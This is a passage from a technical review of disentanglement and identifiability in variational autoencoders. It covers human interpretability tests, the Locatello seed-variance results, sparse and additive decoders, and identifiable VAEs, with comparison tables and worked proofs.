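None of this shows that a person can make sense of the latents. Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*. Participants saw a target image and a second image from the same decoder, with a slider for each latent that changed the second image immediately. They had to adjust the sliders until the two images agreed by at least 90% on artificial data or 75% on handwritten digits, and could skip a target after 30 or 45 seconds. A participant who understood what the sliders did could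 match the target directly instead of by trial and error.

The artificial data were dSprites and "Sinelines", curves that add a straight line to a sine wave and have five known factors, such as slope and frequency. Every model below has five continuous latents, and the semi-supervised one also has a control for which digit to draw. It learned that control from labels:

| Data | Model | Reconstruction error | DCI | MIG | Targets matched |
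|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Plain autoencoder | 6.5 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 15% |
| dSprites | VAE | 8.1 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 51% |
| dSprites | True factors | 8.9 | 1 | 1 | 75% |
| Sinelines | Plain autoencoder | 0.6 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 34% |
| Sinelines | VAE | 3.3 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 63% |
| Sinelines | True factors | 0 | 1 | 1 | 83% |
| Digits | Plain autoencoder | 15.5 | – | – | 38% |
| Digits | VAE | 16.2 | – | – | 40% |
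| Digits | β-TCVAE | 25.4 | – | – | 62% |
| Digits | Semi-supervised β-TCVAE | 20.8 | – | – | 73% |

On the artificial data, the ranking by DCI and MIG matches the ranking by human performance, which gives some support for relying on those scores. On the digits, the total-correlation penalty seems to have made the latents easier to use, but the reconstruction error was 57% higher than the ordinary VAE's. This comparison comes close to measuring the trade-off directly. Using labels improved both ease of use and reconstruction.

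The evidence for the β-TCVAE is weak, though. Only 15 people tested each model on the digits, and the gap between 40% and 62% is well short of the threshold that Ross and colleagues set after running 435 statistical tests. They also dropped participants who matched none of the seven digits, which probably makes the harder models look better. Because the targets come from the decoder, a model that can produce only a few kinds of digit also gives people easier targets. Ross and colleagues considered this but doubt that it explains much, because the semi-supervised model can produce a wider range of digits than the β-TCVAE and people still did better with it.

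Interviews with ten students were consistent with the quantitative results. All ten could label at least one latent of the β-TCVAE and at least one of the semi-supervised model, but on average only 20% could label a given latent of the autoencoder. The students agreed less on labels for the β-TCVAE than for the semi-supervised model, and their β-TCVAE labels often included the digit itself, as in "3-5-6".

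Ross and colleagues also tried a more familiar test, in which people looked at latent traversals or example images and judged whether a latent was low, medium or high. This test failed to separate good models from bad. On Sinelines, with example images, people scored 81% for the autoencoder and 65% for the true factors. Participants said they matched pictures, which is unreliable for phase because a phase near zero looks the same as one near a full turn. Readers make much the same kind of judgement when they look at published traversals.

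### Twelve thousand models

The results so far compare methods on average, but an analyst has to pick one trained model, usually without labels. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) examined whether an analyst can choose a good model this way, using a theorem and a large experiment.

The theorem covers any two or more independent latents with a probability density. It states that there are infinitely many ways to transform them into new latents that have exactly the same distribution, but in which every new latent depends on every old one almost everywhere. The proof uses the rotated-Gaussian construction, and what Locatello and colleagues add is a recipe for rotations that mix everything. Take a vector v of length 1 and form

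A = I − 2vvᵀ

With v = (√0.1, √0.9), the new latents for two Gaussian abilities are

0.8 × verbal − 0.6 × spatial and −0.6 × verbal − 0.8 × spatial

Replacing the 0.1 with any other number between 0 and 0.5 (and adjusting the 0.9 to match) gives another pair. Since a decoder can undo the mixing, a method that learns only from the features must give the same answer whichever pair generated the data, so it will be wrong about at least one of them.

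Locatello and colleagues trained six methods, including the β-VAE, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, on each of seven sets of images with known factors. They used six penalty strengths per method and 50 random seeds per setting, for a total of 12,600 models. A seed sets the random starting weights and the order of the training data, so two runs that differ only in the seed apply the same method to the same data. Every model had ten latents and the same network architecture.

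Stronger penalties generally reduced the total correlation of latents drawn from the encoder, as intended. But analysts usually work with the encoder's means, and the total correlation of those generally went up. The exception was DIP-VAE-I, which penalises correlations between the means directly.

No method was consistently the best at disentangling. The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores on average, and the method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed, and a poor setting with a lucky seed often scored higher than a good setting with an unlucky one. By contrast, the rotation in factor analysis may be arbitrary, but running varimax twice on the same loadings will normally produce the same table.

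This would matter less if an analyst could recognise a lucky run. Locatello and colleagues checked whether reconstruction error, the divergence, the ELBO or the total correlation could pick out the disentangled models, and found no clear pattern. They then tried choosing the settings on data with labels and reusing them with a new seed. The table gives how often this did at least as well as a model picked at random:

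| Where the labels came from | Same score | Different score |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset | 80.7% | 62.6% |
| Different dataset | 59.3% | 54.9% |

Someone without labels for their own data is in the bottom row, where tuning is barely better than a coin toss.

Disentanglement was also supposed to make later tasks easier, so that a classifier trained on the latents would need fewer examples. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained classifiers to predict the true factors from the latents and divided their accuracy with 100 examples by their accuracy with 10,000. Models with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have higher ratios. Higher scores did correlate with higher accuracy on the dSprites datasets and to some degree on 3D shapes, but hardly at all on the other datasets. This correlation may only mean that some of the scores increase when the latents contain more information.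 Locatello and colleagues urge caution about the negative result too, since few of their models were well disentangled, and they did not test whether people found the more disentangled ones easier to interpret.

### Do real models have helpful biases?

The usual reply to the theorem is that the particular encoder and decoder of a real VAE, together with the regularities of real images, may favour the true factors even though the likelihood does not. Locatello and colleagues make this point themselves, concluding that disentanglement may be possible in practice but needs suitable biases in the model and data that match them.

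There is decent evidence that such biases exist. The linear VAE showed that the diagonal encoder favours orthogonal effects. In the study by Ross and colleagues, the VAE and the plain autoencoder had the same network architecture, but on both artificial datasets the VAE had clearly higher disentanglement scores and people matched far more of its targets. Such a consistent advantage would be hard to explain if the theorem described ordinary practice.

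The second condition is harder to meet. dSprites is about as favourable a case as one could design, because a program varies shape, size, orientation and position independently. Kim and Mnih acknowledge that their definition of disentanglement, which allows no correlations or hierarchies among factors, suits artificial data better than most realistic data. On handwritten digits, the VAE's advantage over the autoencoder shrank to 40% against 38%. Even on the artificial benchmarks, results depended heavily on the random seed, so a bias that usually helps does not guarantee a good result from any one model.

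The optimistic view could still be right. Locatello and colleagues used one architecture throughout, so their results give little evidence about whether a different one would have a better inductive bias. They recommend being explicit about these biases or adding weak supervision, such as information about which images share a factor.

### From images to tables of data

Nearly all of this evidence comes from images, whereas factor analysis grew up on tables of test scores. Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Posterior-Calibrated Causal Circuits in Variational Autoencoders*, tested whether findings about image VAEs hold for tabular data. They trained five kinds of VAE on four tables and on dSprites, with three seeds each. Some of their mean squared reconstruction errors were:

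| Data | VAE | FactorVAE | β-TCVAE | β-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | 0.477 | 0.514 | 0.716 | 0.951 |
| Credit default | 0.246 | 0.247 | 0.380 | 0.523 |
| Bank marketing | 0.297 | 0.345 | 0.616 | 0.791 |
| Wine quality | 0.361 | 0.370 | 0.474 | 0.867 |
| dSprites | 0.246 | 0.245 | 0.271 | 0.260 |

With β = 4, the β-VAE's error was two to nearly three times the ordinary VAE's on every table. On the income data, sweeping a latent across its range changed the output about 260 times less than in the ordinary VAE, so there was almost nothing to interpret. FactorVAE lost much less accuracy, as expected from penalising only the total correlation. The β-TCVAE lost a lot, which is surprising because its objective is the same in theory and its penalty was weaker here. The likely cause is the difference in how the two methods estimate the total correlation.

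Roy and colleagues suggest that a large β can work for images because neighbouring pixels carry redundant information. The linear example supports this. With ten tests of each kind instead of one, the second latent would remain in use until β reached 13 instead of 2.2, because the same ability would help predict ten times as many scores. A value of β that works for images with 4,096 pixels can therefore leave the latents unused when the data is a table with 11 columns.

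Roy and colleagues' comparison with images is weaker than their title, "Image-Domain Interpretability Fails on Tabular Data", suggests. They used one value of β and one set of images, and the image results look suspicious. The pixels in dSprites are 0 or 1, so predicting 0.5 everywhere would give an error of 0.25 per pixel. If the errors in the paper's table are averages per pixel, none of the models reconstructed the images well, and the β-VAE had little accuracy to lose. The paper also measured modularity, the degree to which each latent responds to one group of features. Modularity averaged 0.092 on tabular data, about a quarter lower than the 0.125 on dSprites, although the abstract reports a drop of roughly half. Correlated columns, such as education and occupation, would explain some of the drop.

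Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, try to avoid the collapse. Their bfVAE combines the β-VAE and FactorVAE and adds a target C for the divergence. Training minimises

reconstruction error + β |KL − C| + γ × total correlation

C starts at zero and rises to a preset value. With C = 0 and γ = 0, bfVAE is a β-VAE, and with C = 0 and β = 1 it is FactorVAE. When C is positive, the objective penalizes too little information in the latents as well as too much, which helps keep them in use. The objective is then no longer guaranteed to be a lower bound on the log-likelihood, so a low reconstruction error does not imply a good model of the distribution.

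To interpret the result, Lang and colleagues run latent traversals and record how much each reconstructed feature varies. They average these amounts over observations and repeated training runs to get a table with one entry per latent and feature, much like a table of loadings without signs. On the white wine data, one latent affected mainly fixed acidity, citric acid and pH, and another mainly density, alcohol, residual sugar and sulphur dioxide. They also summarise the table with a separation index between 0 and 1, which is high when different latents affect different features and can be computed without knowing the true factors.

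This is Thurstone's simple structure, with the same weakness. If the true factors overlap, a model that separates them too cleanly will score better on the index than the true model. Still, training the model several times and matching the latents across runs is a sensible response to the influence of the seed, and few earlier studies did it.

Across seven datasets, bfVAE usually had the best or second-best separation index. Its effect on reconstruction varied:

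| Data | VAE error | bfVAE error | VAE separation | bfVAE separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, 15 features | 2.18 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| Simulated, 100 features | 1.35 | 0.39 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Handwritten digits | 3.28 | 3.10 | 0.08 | 0.18 |
| Celebrity photographs | 10.16 | 11.07 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

bfVAE improves both reconstruction and separation on three of these four datasets. On the photographs, its reconstruction error is about 9% higher and its separation is somewhat better, though the index remains low.

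The β-VAE results were the opposite of what Roy and colleagues found. The model reconstructed the tables well, with a lower error than bfVAE on the smaller simulated dataset (0.64), but collapsed on the celebrity photographs, where only one latent remained informative. So a β-VAE can collapse on images too, and whether it does depends on how β compares with the structure in the dataset. Its error on the simulated tables was also far below the ordinary VAE's. Sikka and colleagues proved that this can't happen with fully trained models when β is above 1, so either β was below 1 there or the ordinary VAE had not finished training.

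Lang and colleagues generated both simulated datasets from factor analysis models, with four true factors in one and six in the other. This is a fair way to check whether a VAE can recover a known table, and bfVAE found the right number of factors both times. But they compared it only with other VAEs, not with factor analysis, the model that produced the data. An analyst with such a table therefore can't tell from these results whether a neural network was worth using.

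## Can limiting which latents reach which features give both?

The penalties in the β-VAE, FactorVAE and bfVAE act on the latents, so the decoder can still connect every latent to every feature. A sparse decoder restricts these connections so that each feature depends on only a few latents, which is a more direct way to get something like a table of loadings. A latent's effect on a feature can still be curved, and latents that reach the same feature can still interact.

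Its table contains ticks and blanks instead of numbers. A biologist could read off which genes a latent affects, but not by how much or in which direction, since both may change from cell to cell. But the blanks make those details much easier to check. A gene that depends on two latents needs only five traversals, compared with two million in the earlier example, and for a gene that depends on one latent, a single curve shows the whole effect.

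Blanks also rule out many false decoders. Vocabulary depended on verbal ability alone in the true decoder, but on both latents in the earlier twisted decoder. A decoder in which vocabulary can depend on only one latent cannot represent the twist.

### Switching off connections to groups

Ainsworth and colleagues designed their model, the oi-VAE (for "output interpretable"), for features that come in known groups, such as the angles of one joint. Each group g has its own network f⁽ᵍ⁾, and all the networks share the same latents:

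x⁽ᵍ⁾ = f⁽ᵍ⁾(W⁽ᵍ⁾z) + e

The latent-to-group matrix W⁽ᵍ⁾ has one column per latent. If column k is all zeros, latent k cannot affect group g, whatever the network does afterwards.

To get columns of zeros, training maximizes the ELBO minus a penalty called a group lasso, which is λ times the sum of the lengths of all the columns. The group lasso pulls equally hard on a column at every length, so it can shrink the column all the way to zero. A penalty on squared lengths would pull less as the column got shorter, so the column would never quite vanish.

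Ordinary gradient steps would still leave small non-zero numbers, because they tend to overshoot zero. The oi-VAE therefore follows each gradient step, taken without the penalty, with a proximal update that shortens every column by a fixed amount:

W_k ← W_k × max(0, 1 − ηλ/‖W_k‖)

Here η is the step size and ‖W_k‖ is the length of the column. With ηλ = 0.1, a column (0.3, 0.4) of length 0.5 becomes (0.24, 0.32), while a column (0.03, 0.04) of length 0.05 becomes exactly zero. In practice the steps are much smaller, and a column stays nonzero only if the updates that fit the data keep offsetting the shrinkage.

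In a neural network, training can nearly eliminate this penalty by shrinking W and enlarging the weights in the next layer, which leaves the output almost unchanged. Ainsworth and colleagues prevent this with a standard Gaussian prior on the later weights, which adds a penalty of half their squared size. Suppose that λ = 1 and that an effect of size 1 is the product of a weight w in W and a later weight a. The total penalty is w + a²/2, so shrinking w from 1 to 0.1 and enlarging a from 1 to 10 raises it from 1.5 to 50.1.

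The first test of the oi-VAE used small, noisy images with one shaded row, and treated each row of pixels as a group. The model matched each of its eight latents to one row, and when it had 16 latents, it dropped the unneeded ones. This is good evidence that the penalty works, but the decoder in this test was linear, so a sparse linear model could have done the same.

A harder test used recordings of one person walking, with 59 angles from 29 joints. These are the three joints that some of the 16 latents affected most:

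| Latent | Joints |
|---|---|
| 1 | left thigh, shin and foot |
| 2 | head and both parts of the neck |
| 9 | right wrist and both parts of the right arm |
| 12 | left thigh, right foot and the root of the skeleton |
| 6, 11 and 14 | thorax, upper back, lower back |

Most of the groups make anatomical sense, and joints that hardly move in walking, such as the fingers and toes, dropped out. With all ten training recordings, the oi-VAE fit a held-out walk about as well as an ordinary VAE. The poses it generated at random looked physically possible, whereas some of the VAE's did not.

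Latents 6, 11 and 14 show a limit of the method. If several latents reach exactly the same joints, an analyst can mix them with one another and undo the mixing inside those joints' networks without changing any of the table's zeros. The table then shows which latents act on the back, but not what each one does.

Ainsworth and colleagues also fitted 20 latents to magnetic recordings of one person's brain during a listening task. One latent mainly affected the dorsal attention network, which is involved in directing attention, and another affected the default mode network. These matches with known anatomy are encouraging, but the researchers picked these two latents out of 20. In the appendix, they report that the three strongest latents were harder to interpret, and note that the strongest components in brain recordings often reflect eye movements or heartbeats.

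### A mask for every feature

Films and genes rarely come in groups that everyone agrees on. Moran, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiable Deep Generative Models via Sparse Decoding*, therefore gave each feature its own list of latents. In their sparse VAE, feature j is

x_j = f_j(w_j ⊙ z) + e_j

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The mask w_j has one entry per latent, and a zero in position k removes latent k before the network computes feature j. All the features share one network.

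The masks have the same spike-and-slab lasso prior that Ročková and George use for linear loadings. During training, the model estimates the probability p that an entry came from the wide "slab" and not from the narrow "spike" around zero, and the penalty on the entry's absolute value is then

pλ₁ + (1 − p)λ₀

With typical settings of λ₁ = 1 for the slab and λ₀ = 10 for the spike, and even odds between them, the penalty is 9.2 per unit for an entry near 0, 1.9 for an entry of 0.5 and 1.0 for an entry of 1. Small entries therefore shrink quickly while large ones barely change, whereas the group lasso shrinks every column by the same amount. The model also learns the share of features each latent affects, which helps it remove surplus latents.

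The sparse VAE's objective has no counterpart to the oi-VAE's prior on the later weights, so training could in principle shrink all the masks while the network compensates. The experiments suggest that this is not a serious problem, at least on small artificial datasets.

In one of these, Moran and colleagues generated 1,000 observations of seven features from two latents with a correlation of 0.6:

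| Feature | Expected value | Depends on latent 1 | Depends on latent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z₁ | ✓ | |
| 2 | 2z₁ | ✓ | |
| 3 | 3z₁² | ✓ | |
| 4 | 4z₂ | | ✓ |
| 5 | 5z₂ | | ✓ |
| 6 | 6 sin z₂ | | ✓ |
| 7 | 7z₁z₂ | ✓ | ✓ |

The sparse VAE started with five latents, set three columns of the mask to zero, and recovered the pattern of ticks. An ordinary VAE recovered the second latent fairly well but not the first. In repeated simulations with different correlations, the sparse VAE always had the higher DCI disentanglement score, though its score fell once the correlation passed 0.4. Reducing the penalty to almost nothing made the results only slightly worse, since the masks were still fairly sparse.

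The ticks do not show that feature 3 follows a U-shaped curve or that features 1 and 2 follow straight lines. An analyst would have to plot the features to see their shapes, but six of the seven need only one curve each.

### Why two anchors can be enough

Moran and colleagues prove that a sparse decoder can have unique latents even when the latents are correlated. They assume that:

- each latent has at least two anchor features, and both respond to it in exactly the same way
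- an anchor covaries more with another anchor of the same latent than with any other feature
- the variance of each latent is larger than its covariance with any other latent

The last condition would fail if every article about sport also discussed politics and vice versa, because nothing in the data would then separate the two topics.

The proof has two parts. If the anchors are known, each is a noisy view of a single latent, so a solution that mixed latents would contradict the masks. If the anchors are unknown, they can be identified from the covariances, much as in the linear result of Bing, Bunea and colleagues.

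The latents are then unique up to their order and an invertible function applied to each one. For example, z₁ can be replaced by z₁³ if the decoder undoes the change. The theorem therefore supports the ticks but not a loading, because even the size of one unit of a latent is undetermined. Fixing each latent's distribution as a standard Gaussian leaves only its sign undetermined, but the unit is then a convention.

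The second part of the proof has a weakness. It approximates the covariances by replacing the decoder with the straight line tangent to it at the average value of the latents. In the earlier temperature example, both electricity meters follow t² − 1, which is flat at the average temperature, so the approximation gives them a covariance of 0 when the true value is 2.

*Nonlinear multi-study sparse factor analysis* (Moran and Krishnan, 2026) gives a stronger theorem without this approximation. If two anchors respond to a latent as f(z) and c·f(z), the second's covariance with any other feature is c times the first's, so their rows in the covariance matrix are proportional. Under the theorem's assumptions, no other pair of features has this property. The theorem also shows that the data determine the number of latents and the pattern of zeros. The anchors no longer need identical responses,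 so z₁ and 2z₁ qualify, but each response must always rise or always fall as the latent increases.

That last requirement matters because the two meters have proportional rows, so from the covariances they would look like anchors of a second latent, separate from temperature. This is the same mistake as in factor analysis. The theorem avoids it by excluding such features, but an analyst cannot tell from the covariances alone whether the exclusion is justified.

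The seven-feature example also violates the new conditions. Features 3 and 7 covary with each other and with nothing else, so they look like anchors of a third latent. The sparse VAE still found the right answer, probably because it fits the whole distribution and not just the covariances. Neither theorem guarantees that training will find the true masks. Moran and Krishnan found that identifying the anchors directly from the correlation matrix and fixing their masks worked less well than the sparse prior.

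### How well does a sparse decoder fit real data?

Moran and colleagues compared the sparse VAE with five other models. One of them, variational sparse coding, makes the latents themselves mostly zero and leaves the connections dense. The first three columns of results give the negative log-likelihood on held-out data, where lower is better:

| Model | MovieLens | PeerRead | Shifted PeerRead | Cell-type accuracy |
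|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse VAE | 170.9 | 245.0 | 52.4 | 95% |
| VAE | 175.9 | 252.6 | 54.6 | 94% |
| β-VAE (β = 2) | 178.2 | 254.5 | 54.7 | – |
| Variational sparse coding | 192.2 | 252.9 | 58.7 | 89% |
| NMF | 198.6 | 267.2 | 60.1 | 91% |
| oi-VAE | 212.1 | 260.6 | 65.7 | 80% |

The sparse VAE fit two datasets better than the ordinary VAE did, although it can represent fewer functions. One dataset, MovieLens, records which of 300 popular films each of 100,000 people rated highly. The other, PeerRead, contains counts of 500 words in about 11,000 abstracts of computer science papers. Restricting the connections therefore need not worsen the fit, and can improve it when the restriction roughly matches the data.

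Limiting which latents reach which features does not always give both interpretability and expressiveness, as the oi-VAE shows. On MovieLens it fit worse than NMF, a linear method that is just as easy to read, so its nonlinear decoder brought no benefit. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the oi-VAE, because these films do not come in known groups and Moran and colleagues used only one penalty strength. Still, an analyst who chose the oi-VAE for its readable structure would have got a much worse fit.

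For the shifted test, they generated word counts from 20 topics. In the training data, half of the topics were noisy copies of the other half, while in the test data all 20 varied as they had in the original abstracts. They expected the sparse VAE to be more robust to this change because it ties each latent to a few words. It fit best, but it was no more robust than the ordinary VAE. Both models' scores worsened by 3.8 between the mildest shift and the most severe.

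The last column gives the accuracy of a simple classifier that predicts a cell's type from its latents, for 3,005 cells from mouse cortex. The difference between the sparse VAE and the VAE is smaller than the variation between runs, so this test mainly shows that the masks did not reduce accuracy.

The sparse VAE's latents seem about as easy to interpret as NMF's factors. On MovieLens, one sparse VAE latent had its largest mask entries for *The Fifth Element*, *Alien*, *Gattaca* and *Aliens*, and another for *A Bug's Life*, *Monsters, Inc.* and two *Toy Story* films. NMF found similar groups, with only an occasional misplaced film, such as *Toy Story* among the *Star Wars* films. On the abstracts, NMF's word lists were arguably clearer. Its "agent, action, policy, state, game" is easier to name than the sparse VAE's "information, feature, complex, sparse, probability".

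The sparse VAE's advantage over NMF is that it fits the data better. The size of that advantage is uncertain because Moran and colleagues scored every model by a likelihood, while the standard software they used for NMF minimises squared error by default. They also did not test a sparse VAE with a linear decoder, which would have isolated the benefit of a nonlinear one.

Moran and Krishnan come closer to such a test, using artificial data from three studies. Some latents are common to all the studies and others belong to only one, and the masks specify which are which. A third of the 100 features depend on the squares of the latents. Across 30 datasets, their model recovered the pattern of connections better than a linear factor model followed by varimax. This is expected, since the squares are uncorrelated with the latents and a linear model cannot place them in the right column. The result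 shows what a nonlinear model can add when the true relationships are strongly nonlinear, but not how often that is the case in real data.

### When does a blank mean "no effect"?

A zero in a mask means that the latent does not affect the feature, as long as the network's output is the feature's expected value. For films and words, Moran and colleagues instead passed the outputs through a softmax. A latent can then change a film's probability by changing the scores of other films, as in LDVAE, so a zero rules out only a direct effect. Their theorem does not cover these models because it assumes Gaussian noise.

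Gene counts raise the same difficulty, because a sequencing machine reads a limited number of molecules, so a rise in one gene lowers the share of the rest. In simulations of 5,000 genes that included this effect, Moran and Krishnan found that some latents appeared to affect a large part of the genome. When they scored the masks, they left out latents connected to more than a quarter of the genes. On real data, an analyst would not know whether such a latent reflected biology or the normalisation. They also fitted the model to gene expression in the blood platelets of 1,463 people, some healthy and others with cancer, heart disease or multiple sclerosis. They report meaningful factors, but nobody knows the true connections in these data.

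The size of a non-zero mask entry is also harder to interpret than the size of a loading, because the entry multiplies the latent before it enters the network, which can then amplify or flatten the result. Ranking films by their mask entries, or joints by the lengths of their columns, gives at best a rough idea of importance.

Sparse masks need each feature to mean the same thing in every sample. A gene is the same gene in every cell, but a pixel might show a cat's ear in one photograph and a sofa in the next, so no fixed list of latents suits it. Moran and Aragam add that changing a single pixel is rarely a meaningful intervention, whereas changing a gene's activity often is.

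The sparse VAE also requires more computation, because each feature has its own mask and the network therefore receives a different input for each one. For MovieLens, it needs 300 passes through the decoder at each training step, whereas an ordinary VAE needs one. Moran and Krishnan use the same construction with 5,000 genes, so the computation is evidently feasible at that size.

### Giving every latent its own curve

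A mask still allows the latents that reach a feature to interact in any way. An additive decoder forbids interactions instead, and can leave all the connections in place:

x_j = f_j₁(z₁) + f_j₂(z₂) + … + e_j

With an additive decoder, the table of loadings becomes a table of curves, one for each pair of latent and feature. Factor analysis is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. In the temperature example, an additive decoder with one latent could correctly show a rising line for each thermometer and a U-shaped curve for each meter. An additive decoder cannot represent a feature such as z₁z₂, in which the latents interact.

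Adding up separate curves does not in itself make the latents unique, since a linear model does so too and an analyst can rotate its factors. Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023), in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, prove that sufficiently curved effects remove the problem. Suppose that one feature is z₁², and turn the latents by 45 degrees, so that z₁ = (w₁ + w₂)/√2. The feature becomes

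z₁² = ½w₁² + w₁w₂ + ½w₂²

The middle term is an interaction, so no additive decoder can represent this feature with the rotated latents. Rotating the latents in a linear model produces no such term. Nonlinearity therefore helps identify the latents here, although it makes an unrestricted decoder very ambiguous.

A single curved feature may not reveal the rotation. If the only feature were z₁² + z₂², the interactions from the two squares would cancel. The theorem therefore requires the latents to bend the features in different ways. Formally, each latent has a list of slopes across all the features and a list of second derivatives, and no list from any latent may be a weighted sum of the other lists. This requires at least two features per latent. The theorem also assumes that there is no noise, that the model reconstructs the data perfectly with the right number of latents, and that the true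 decoder is additive. Under these assumptions, the latents can depend on one another in almost any way.

Lachapelle and colleagues also allow latents to interact within a block but not between blocks. They describe the choice of blocks as a trade-off between identifiability and expressiveness. Smaller blocks give a stronger identifiability guarantee but let the decoder represent fewer functions. If one block contains every latent, the decoder is unrestricted and there is no meaningful guarantee.

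They tested this on images of two balls that moved up and down, excluding from training every image with both balls in the upper half. Additive and unrestricted decoders both reconstructed the training images well. The rank correlation between true and learned latents averaged 0.92 for the additive decoder and 0.71 for the unrestricted one. The additive decoder could also produce images with both balls in the upper half, because it had learned each ball's contribution separately.

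In real scenes, objects can block one another from view. When one ball passes in front of another, the image is no longer the sum of two separate images, so an additive decoder cannot represent it. The researchers removed all such images from the experiments in which the balls could also move sideways.

Gene expression may suit additive decoders better, and biologists can already use them in standard software. *DRVI*, a version of scVI in scvi-tools, decodes groups of latents independently and, by default, adds up their contributions to each gene's expression. An analyst can then measure how much each group contributes to each gene. The usual model for counts still divides by a total afterwards, so the final shares are not strictly additive.

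Forbidding interactions altogether may be too strict for biology, where one gene often matters only if another is active. Märtens and Yau (2020), in *Neural Decomposition*, keep the interactions but put them in a separate term. For a latent z and a known quantity c, such as the treatment a cell received, each feature is

f(z, c) = f₀ + f_z(z) + f_c(c) + f_zc(z, c)

A neural network for the interaction term could easily absorb the other terms. If the true effect is 2z + zc, the interaction term could represent all of it as z(2 + c), and an analyst would wrongly conclude that z has no effect of its own. Märtens and Yau therefore require the interaction to average to zero over c for every value of z, and over z for every value of c. When c is spread evenly around zero, z(2 + c) averages to 2z over c, so the 2z has to move into the separate effect of z. The variance of a feature then splits into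 shares for z, c and their interaction. A feature such as zc would have all its variance in the interaction share, whereas a table of average effects would show no effect.

On artificial data with 25 features, this model recovered the true shares. A linear decoder missed the curved effects, and a nonlinear decoder without the averaging rule gave arbitrary shares. The rule makes the split unique only once the latents are fixed. Märtens and Yau say that making the latents themselves unique would take further restrictions, such as curves that only rise or only fall.

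They also fitted the model to data on 7,500 genes from 820 immune cells, each exposed to one of two bacterial stimulants. A single latent roughly tracked the time since exposure. An earlier linear analysis had found that three genes, including *Tnf*, responded differently over time to the two stimulants, but that could have been an artefact of fitting straight lines to curved data. The neural model found the same differences, and its fitted effects were nearly straight, so the linear model had been good enough for these three genes.

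## What extra information makes a deep model's latents unique?

A known quantity, such as the treatment in Märtens and Yau's model, can also help determine the latents. With the right extra information, the decoder can be almost any one-to-one function and need not be sparse or additive.

### A label that changes the latents

The twisted decoder fit as well as the true one only because the latents formed a round Gaussian cloud. Suppose the data come from several groups of people, and verbal ability varies more in one group than in the others. That group's cloud is oval, so the twist would distort it. All the groups share one decoder, so the twisted decoder no longer fits the data.

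Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, built the identifiable VAE, or iVAE, on this idea. Each observation x comes with a second observed variable u, such as a class label or the time of measurement. The latents are independent given u, with the prior

p(z|u) = ∏ᵢ [ Qᵢ(zᵢ) / Zᵢ(u) ] exp( Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ(zᵢ) λᵢⱼ(u) )

Each Tᵢⱼ is a function of one latent, weighted by λᵢⱼ(u). Qᵢ is another function of that latent, and Zᵢ(u) normalizes the distribution. For a Gaussian latent, the T functions are z and z², and the weights depend on the latent's mean and variance. The decoder still has the form x = f(z) + e.

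If there are n latents with m weights each, the theorem requires nm + 1 distinct values of u. The changes in the weights between those values must also be linearly independent, so that no comparison repeats what the others already reveal. For five Gaussian latents, this gives:

| What changes with u | Values of u needed | Ambiguity that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Means only | 6 | linear mixing of the latents |
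| Variances only | 6 | order, and a separate transformation of each latent |
| Means and variances | 11 | order, and a separate transformation of each latent |

An analyst could easily miss the limitation in the first row. If older pupils have higher average abilities than younger ones but the same spread of abilities, using age as u removes the twist but not the rotation problem of factor analysis.

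### Why comparing groups works

Take two latents with mean zero, and three groups:

| Group | Variance of verbal ability | Variance of spatial ability |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 |

The proof first removes the noise, whose distribution it treats as known. The log-density of a set of scores x is then the log-density of the latents that produced it, plus a term for how much the decoder stretches space at that point. The stretching is complicated and unknown, but it is the same in every group, so it cancels when we subtract one group from another:

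log p(x|B) − log p(x|A) = z₁²/4 − 0.35

log p(x|C) − log p(x|A) = z₂²/4 − 0.35

The left-hand sides depend only on how common the scores x are in each group, which unlimited data would reveal. A rival model might assume different variances, but if it fits equally well, its squared latents must be weighted sums of the true ones, plus a constant:

w₁² = a z₁² + b z₂² + c

The latent w₁ varies smoothly and takes both positive and negative values, so it must be zero along a whole curve between the positive and negative regions. If a and b were both positive, the right-hand side could be zero along a curve only if c were negative, but then it would be negative inside that curve, which is impossible for a square. If either a or b were negative, the right-hand side would also be negative somewhere. So w₁ can depend on only one of the true latents.

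The two variances have to change differently across groups. If they always doubled together, comparing the groups would reveal only z₁² + z₂², the squared distance from the centre. The twist preserves that distance, so the twisted latents would again fit the data.

Real data may also violate the assumptions. Abilities probably correlate even among people of the same age, so they would not be independent given u. The label must affect the features only through the latents. A label for the laboratory that measured a cell would usually violate this, because different equipment changes the decoder.

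Khemakhem and colleagues tested the iVAE on artificial data with five latents and five features, divided into 40 segments of 1,000 observations, with the segment number as u. They paired each learned latent with a true one and averaged the correlations. The iVAE scored above 0.95, while an ordinary VAE, a β-VAE and a β-TCVAE all did much worse. This is strong evidence that the method works when its assumptions hold, as they did here by design. They also applied the iVAE to brain scans of the hippocampus, where the true latents are unknown. Its latents led to two causal links that are anatomically impossible as direct effects, but both matched indirect ones.

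A further theorem states that training an iVAE on unlimited data finds the right latents if the optimiser reaches the highest possible ELBO and the encoder can match every true posterior. The experiments used a Gaussian encoder with a diagonal covariance, which generally cannot match them. Khemakhem and colleagues withdrew a claim that their identifiability result covers discrete data after finding an error in the proof. The result therefore does not cover gene counts, word counts or right-or-wrong test answers.

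### Pairs that share some of their factors

Consecutive frames of a film of a robot arm are usually alike in most respects. One joint may have moved while the lighting and background stayed the same. Locatello, Poole and colleagues (2020) prove in *Weakly-Supervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* that pairs like these can make the latents unique, even if nobody records which factors changed.

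To see why, suppose a person's verbal ability rises from 1 to 2 while their spatial ability stays at 0. In the earlier twisted model, the latents move from (0, 1) to (−2, 0), so both change. If we know that only one factor differs between the two observations, we can reject the twisted model.

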